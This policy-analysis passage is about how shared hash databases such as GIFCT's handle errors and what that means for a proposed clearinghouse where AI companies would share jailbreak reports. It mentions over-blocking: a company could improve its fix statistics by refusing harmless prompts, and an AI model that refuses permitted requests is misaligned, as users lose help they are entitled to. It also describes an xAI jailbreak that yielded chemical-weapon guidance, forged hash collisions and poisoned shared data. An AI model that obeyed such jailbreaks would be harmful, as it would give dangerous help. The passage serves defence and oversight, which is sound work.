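GIFCT's labels help members decide which entries to use. For example, a company can match only against footage of particular attacks and ignore entries labelled as glorification. At the end of 2025, 92 per cent of the fingerprints had a label for the type of behaviour shown, up from 91 per cent a year earlier.

The database also has to record who submitted each entry, because GIFCT relies on contributors to correct their own entries. That reliance becomes a problem when a contributor leaves. X, formerly Twitter, was a founding member with access to the database, but it left GIFCT in 2025. If X submitted any mistaken entries, the company best able to recognise them is no longer there to correct them. An operator could transfer a departed member's entries to other members that have found and reviewed matching copies, and retire the rest.

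Members can see each other's feedback on an entry, so they can stop using a disputed one before its contributor decides what to do. The design is good, but members rarely use it. In 2022, 1.63 per cent of the fingerprints had feedback from someone other than the contributor. GIFCT held workshops in 2023 to encourage more feedback (GIFCT, 2024), but the share was still only about 2 per cent at the end of both 2024 and 2025.

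One likely reason is that feedback takes a moderator's time and mostly benefits other companies. A member that finds a bad entry can just ignore it. It might help if moderators who cleared a match had to record whether the entry was wrong or just didn't break their own company's rules. Otherwise, the database would fill up with objections that only reflected differences in policy.

The 2022 feedback figures are also easy to misread. Members disagreed with 6 per cent of the 34,014 fingerprints that had feedback, or about 2,000, which GIFCT also expressed as 0.097 per cent of the whole database. Neither percentage is an error rate. The 0.097 per cent figure treats every entry without feedback as correct, and the 6 per cent figure covers only entries with feedback, which members are more likely to give when they doubt a match. GIFCT warned against extrapolating from these figures.

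GIFCT got slightly better evidence that year by asking several members to check random samples of their own entries. They found no significant quality problems, only a very small number of wrong labels and even fewer entries that didn't belong. Errors were slightly more common among entries with feedback from another member, which suggests that the feedback helps find them. But the members were checking their own work, and GIFCT published neither the sample sizes nor the number of errors. Some entries couldn't be checked because the contributor no longer had the original.

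### What became of the 2024 review?

In 2024, researchers from START, an American consortium that studies terrorism, led a review of the database and recommended ways to make it more transparent and accurate. In February 2025, GIFCT (2025) promised to implement recommendations from the review throughout the year.

It is unclear which of the review's recommendations GIFCT implemented. In the database chapter of its report for 2025, GIFCT doesn't mention the review or list any recommendations it has carried out. It now publishes the number of fingerprints for each attack, whereas the previous report gave only percentages, but this change may be unrelated to the review. GIFCT had also said that it was working to address the barriers to giving feedback, in line with the review's findings, but the share of entries with feedback hardly changed. It planned to set up a new group of members in 2026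 to discuss further improvements.

### Which false matches would Apple's rule have stopped?

Apple's 2021 plan for scanning iCloud photos had a strong safeguard against accidental matches. Apple would have acted on an account only if it had about 30 matches, and only after checking the matching pictures with a secret second hash and having a person look at them.

Suppose someone has N harmless photos, and each has a probability p of matching the list by accident. If Np is small and the matches are independent, the chance of k false matches is about

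(Np)^k / k!.

Apple cautiously assumed one false match per million photos. At that rate, an account with 20,000 photos would have an average of 0.02 false matches (Np). About one such account in 50 would have a false match, and about one in 5,000 would have two. An account of this size would almost certainly never have 30.

This calculation fails if the photos resemble each other. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical portraits may get 40 nearly identical fingerprints, so if one accidentally matches a list entry, all of them could. An operator can avoid this by counting how many different list entries an account matches instead of how many of its photos match.

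However, an attacker can deliberately make as many collisions as the rule requires. At the success rate that Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues reached with NeuralHash, 30 forgeries would take about 33 attempts. That is more work than a single forgery, and all 30 altered pictures would have to reach the victim. The attacker would still have to get past the second hash and the reviewers.

| What happens | Does the count of 30 stop it? | Does human review stop it? |
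|---|---|---|
| A few accidental matches | Yes | Not needed |
| Many similar photos match by accident | Not if the system counts every photo | Usually |
| Someone sends a person dozens of forged matches | No | Usually, but it takes up reviewers' time |
| The list contains a harmless picture by mistake | Usually, since few people would have 30 such pictures | Yes, if reviewers judge the picture and not just the match |
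| Someone plants real abuse images on another person's device | Not if there are enough of them | No, because the matches are correct |

Reviewers would have the most trouble with adult pornography, since a picture doesn't always show how old someone is.

Apple's minimum count also meant that someone with 20 known abuse images would not have been reported, however certain the matches were. Apple accepted this to protect innocent people, but a company that already reviews every match has less reason to do so.

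A match count would work much less well for prompts, because prompt fingerprints make many more mistakes. The embedding database that Galinkin and Sablotny tested wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of harmless prompts. At that rate, a user who sent 1,000 harmless prompts would have about 31 false matches, enough to trigger a review under Apple's rule. The threshold would have to be much higher for heavy users, or be based on the share of their prompts that match. A company also can't wait for 30 matches before blocking a prompt if the answer could help someone build a weapon. It makes more sense to use a count to decide whether to suspend an account, and a separate rule to decide whether to answer a prompt.

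### A flag or an automatic block?

In GIFCT's example of how its database works, a human reviewer confirms a match before the company acts. GIFCT does not require this, and members can remove matches automatically. The Global Network Initiative points out that smaller platforms have less capacity for review, so they may depend most on other companies' judgement. It recommends human review for high-risk signals in particular.

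A video site can hide an upload for an hour while someone reviews it, but a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds, so a person can usually review a match only afterwards. The company must block the prompt, answer it and flag it for later review, or do something in between, such as sending it to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with some requests. Using a weaker model prevents harm only if that model can't give dangerous help.

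The right response to a match depends on how dangerous the listed jailbreak is and how sure the company is that the entry is correct. For example, a company might block matches to an unconfirmed entry for a dangerous jailbreak, but lift the block after two days if no one has confirmed the entry. If the jailbreak only produces rude jokes, the company could wait for confirmation before blocking anything.

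### Recalling an entry from every member

When a contributor withdraws an entry from GIFCT's database, other members may keep acting on it until they next access the database and see that it has been removed. Frequent updates are an easy way to shorten this delay, but they only help once someone has noticed the mistake and the contributor has agreed to withdraw the entry.

GIFCT described one recall in 2022. A member objected to two fingerprints, and the contributor found that they came from a music video that contained nothing violent, graphic or explicit. It withdrew them and checked other entries. Where it no longer had the original, it withdrew the entry as a precaution. The feedback system worked, but the database may also have lost correct entries because nobody could check them any more. Contributors could avoid such losses by keeping the originals for longer, though privacy laws limit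 how long they can keep some material.

Withdrawing one fingerprint may not be enough, so the operator should also look for near-identical copies that other members have submitted. It could also keep a record of withdrawn items, so that nobody unknowingly repeats the mistake by adding the same picture again.

Deleting the entry also doesn't restore the posts and accounts that companies have already removed. To restore them, each member must have kept the content and a record of which entry led to which removal. The Global Network Initiative warns that removed content may be impossible to recover, even when it is valuable as evidence. Unless the law requires otherwise, companies can reduce this risk by hiding disputed posts and not deleting them until the time for appeals has passed.

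A user can appeal only to the company that removed the post, which may restore it but leave the entry on the list, as Meta did with the Colombian cartoon. The Global Network Initiative recommends that people be able to contest the entries themselves. The simplest way to link appeals to entries would be to treat a successful appeal as feedback on the entry that caused the match, and to suspend automatic removals based on that entry after two or three such appeals. Only appeals upheld by a reviewer should count, because an attacker could appeal against correct entries.

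It would also help if operators published how many errors they found and how long they took to correct them. BSR, a non-profit that has advised GIFCT on human rights, warned the Tech Coalition that openness about Lantern might help people manipulate it, and suggested showing some information only to a selected group. Totals such as the number of withdrawn entries would almost always be safe to publish, but the exact number of appeals needed to suspend an entry might not be.

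### Who would verify a reported jailbreak?

People who find a jailbreak may not get a company to look at it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported one to xAI that worked for a wide range of harmful requests, and included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports of model weaknesses involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from people they have accepted who have signed a confidentiality agreement. A shared database needs reporters to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness, and it is unclear whether these people may do so. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows such warnings and is open to anyone, but it doesn't pay.

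In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked. It would grade the reports on a common scale with help from outside specialists, then notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix the problem before the finder could publish. The clearinghouse could also store shared jailbreaks for training classifiers, so it would need to screen them for poisoned examples.

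Their model is CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems directly to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and it will work only if AI companies respond to the reports.

Someone would still have to test each jailbreak. A tester can find out fairly quickly whether a prompt gets a model to comply by running it several times on each company's model. Judging whether the answer would help someone make a weapon takes a specialist, who may need days. A company can block the prompt before the specialist finishes, but the specialist's opinion affects how much the finder gets paid and how urgently other companies should respond.

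Operators may also have many entries to test. Research involving one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of widely effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Paying for reports would attract more of them, including many versions of the same attack.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how long verification should take. Under older customs, people who found software flaws gave companies a few months' notice before publishing them. That would be far too long to wait before the first warning about a jailbreak, because some AI companies can now train a new classifier within a day. If the clearinghouse spent a week grading a report before telling anyone, that could take longer than the fix. It would be better for the clearinghouse to send companies the report immediately, marked as unverified, and let them test it on their own models while the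 specialists work. The drawback is that more people would see a working jailbreak before anyone had fixed it.

Companies also need to agree on which reports are urgent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that each company now grades reports by its own rules and has an incentive to understate the danger. They welcome the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which Anthropic published with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the US government intervened over Fable 5, and want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. A common scale would make serious reports harder for a company to play down. But a severity grade only describes how much harm a jailbreak could do if the report is accurate. A saboteur would claim the highest severity to get a false entry onto every list quickly, so a database should record separately whether anyone has reproduced the result.

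Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want independent experts to hear appeals from researchers who think a company has underrated their jailbreak. The proposal contains nothing similar for users whose harmless prompts get blocked after a fix. The statistics it asks for would not show this problem either, since they cover the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time each company takes to fix them. A company could improve all three by blocking more prompts of every kind, unless it also had to publish how many harmless prompts it refused before and after each fix.
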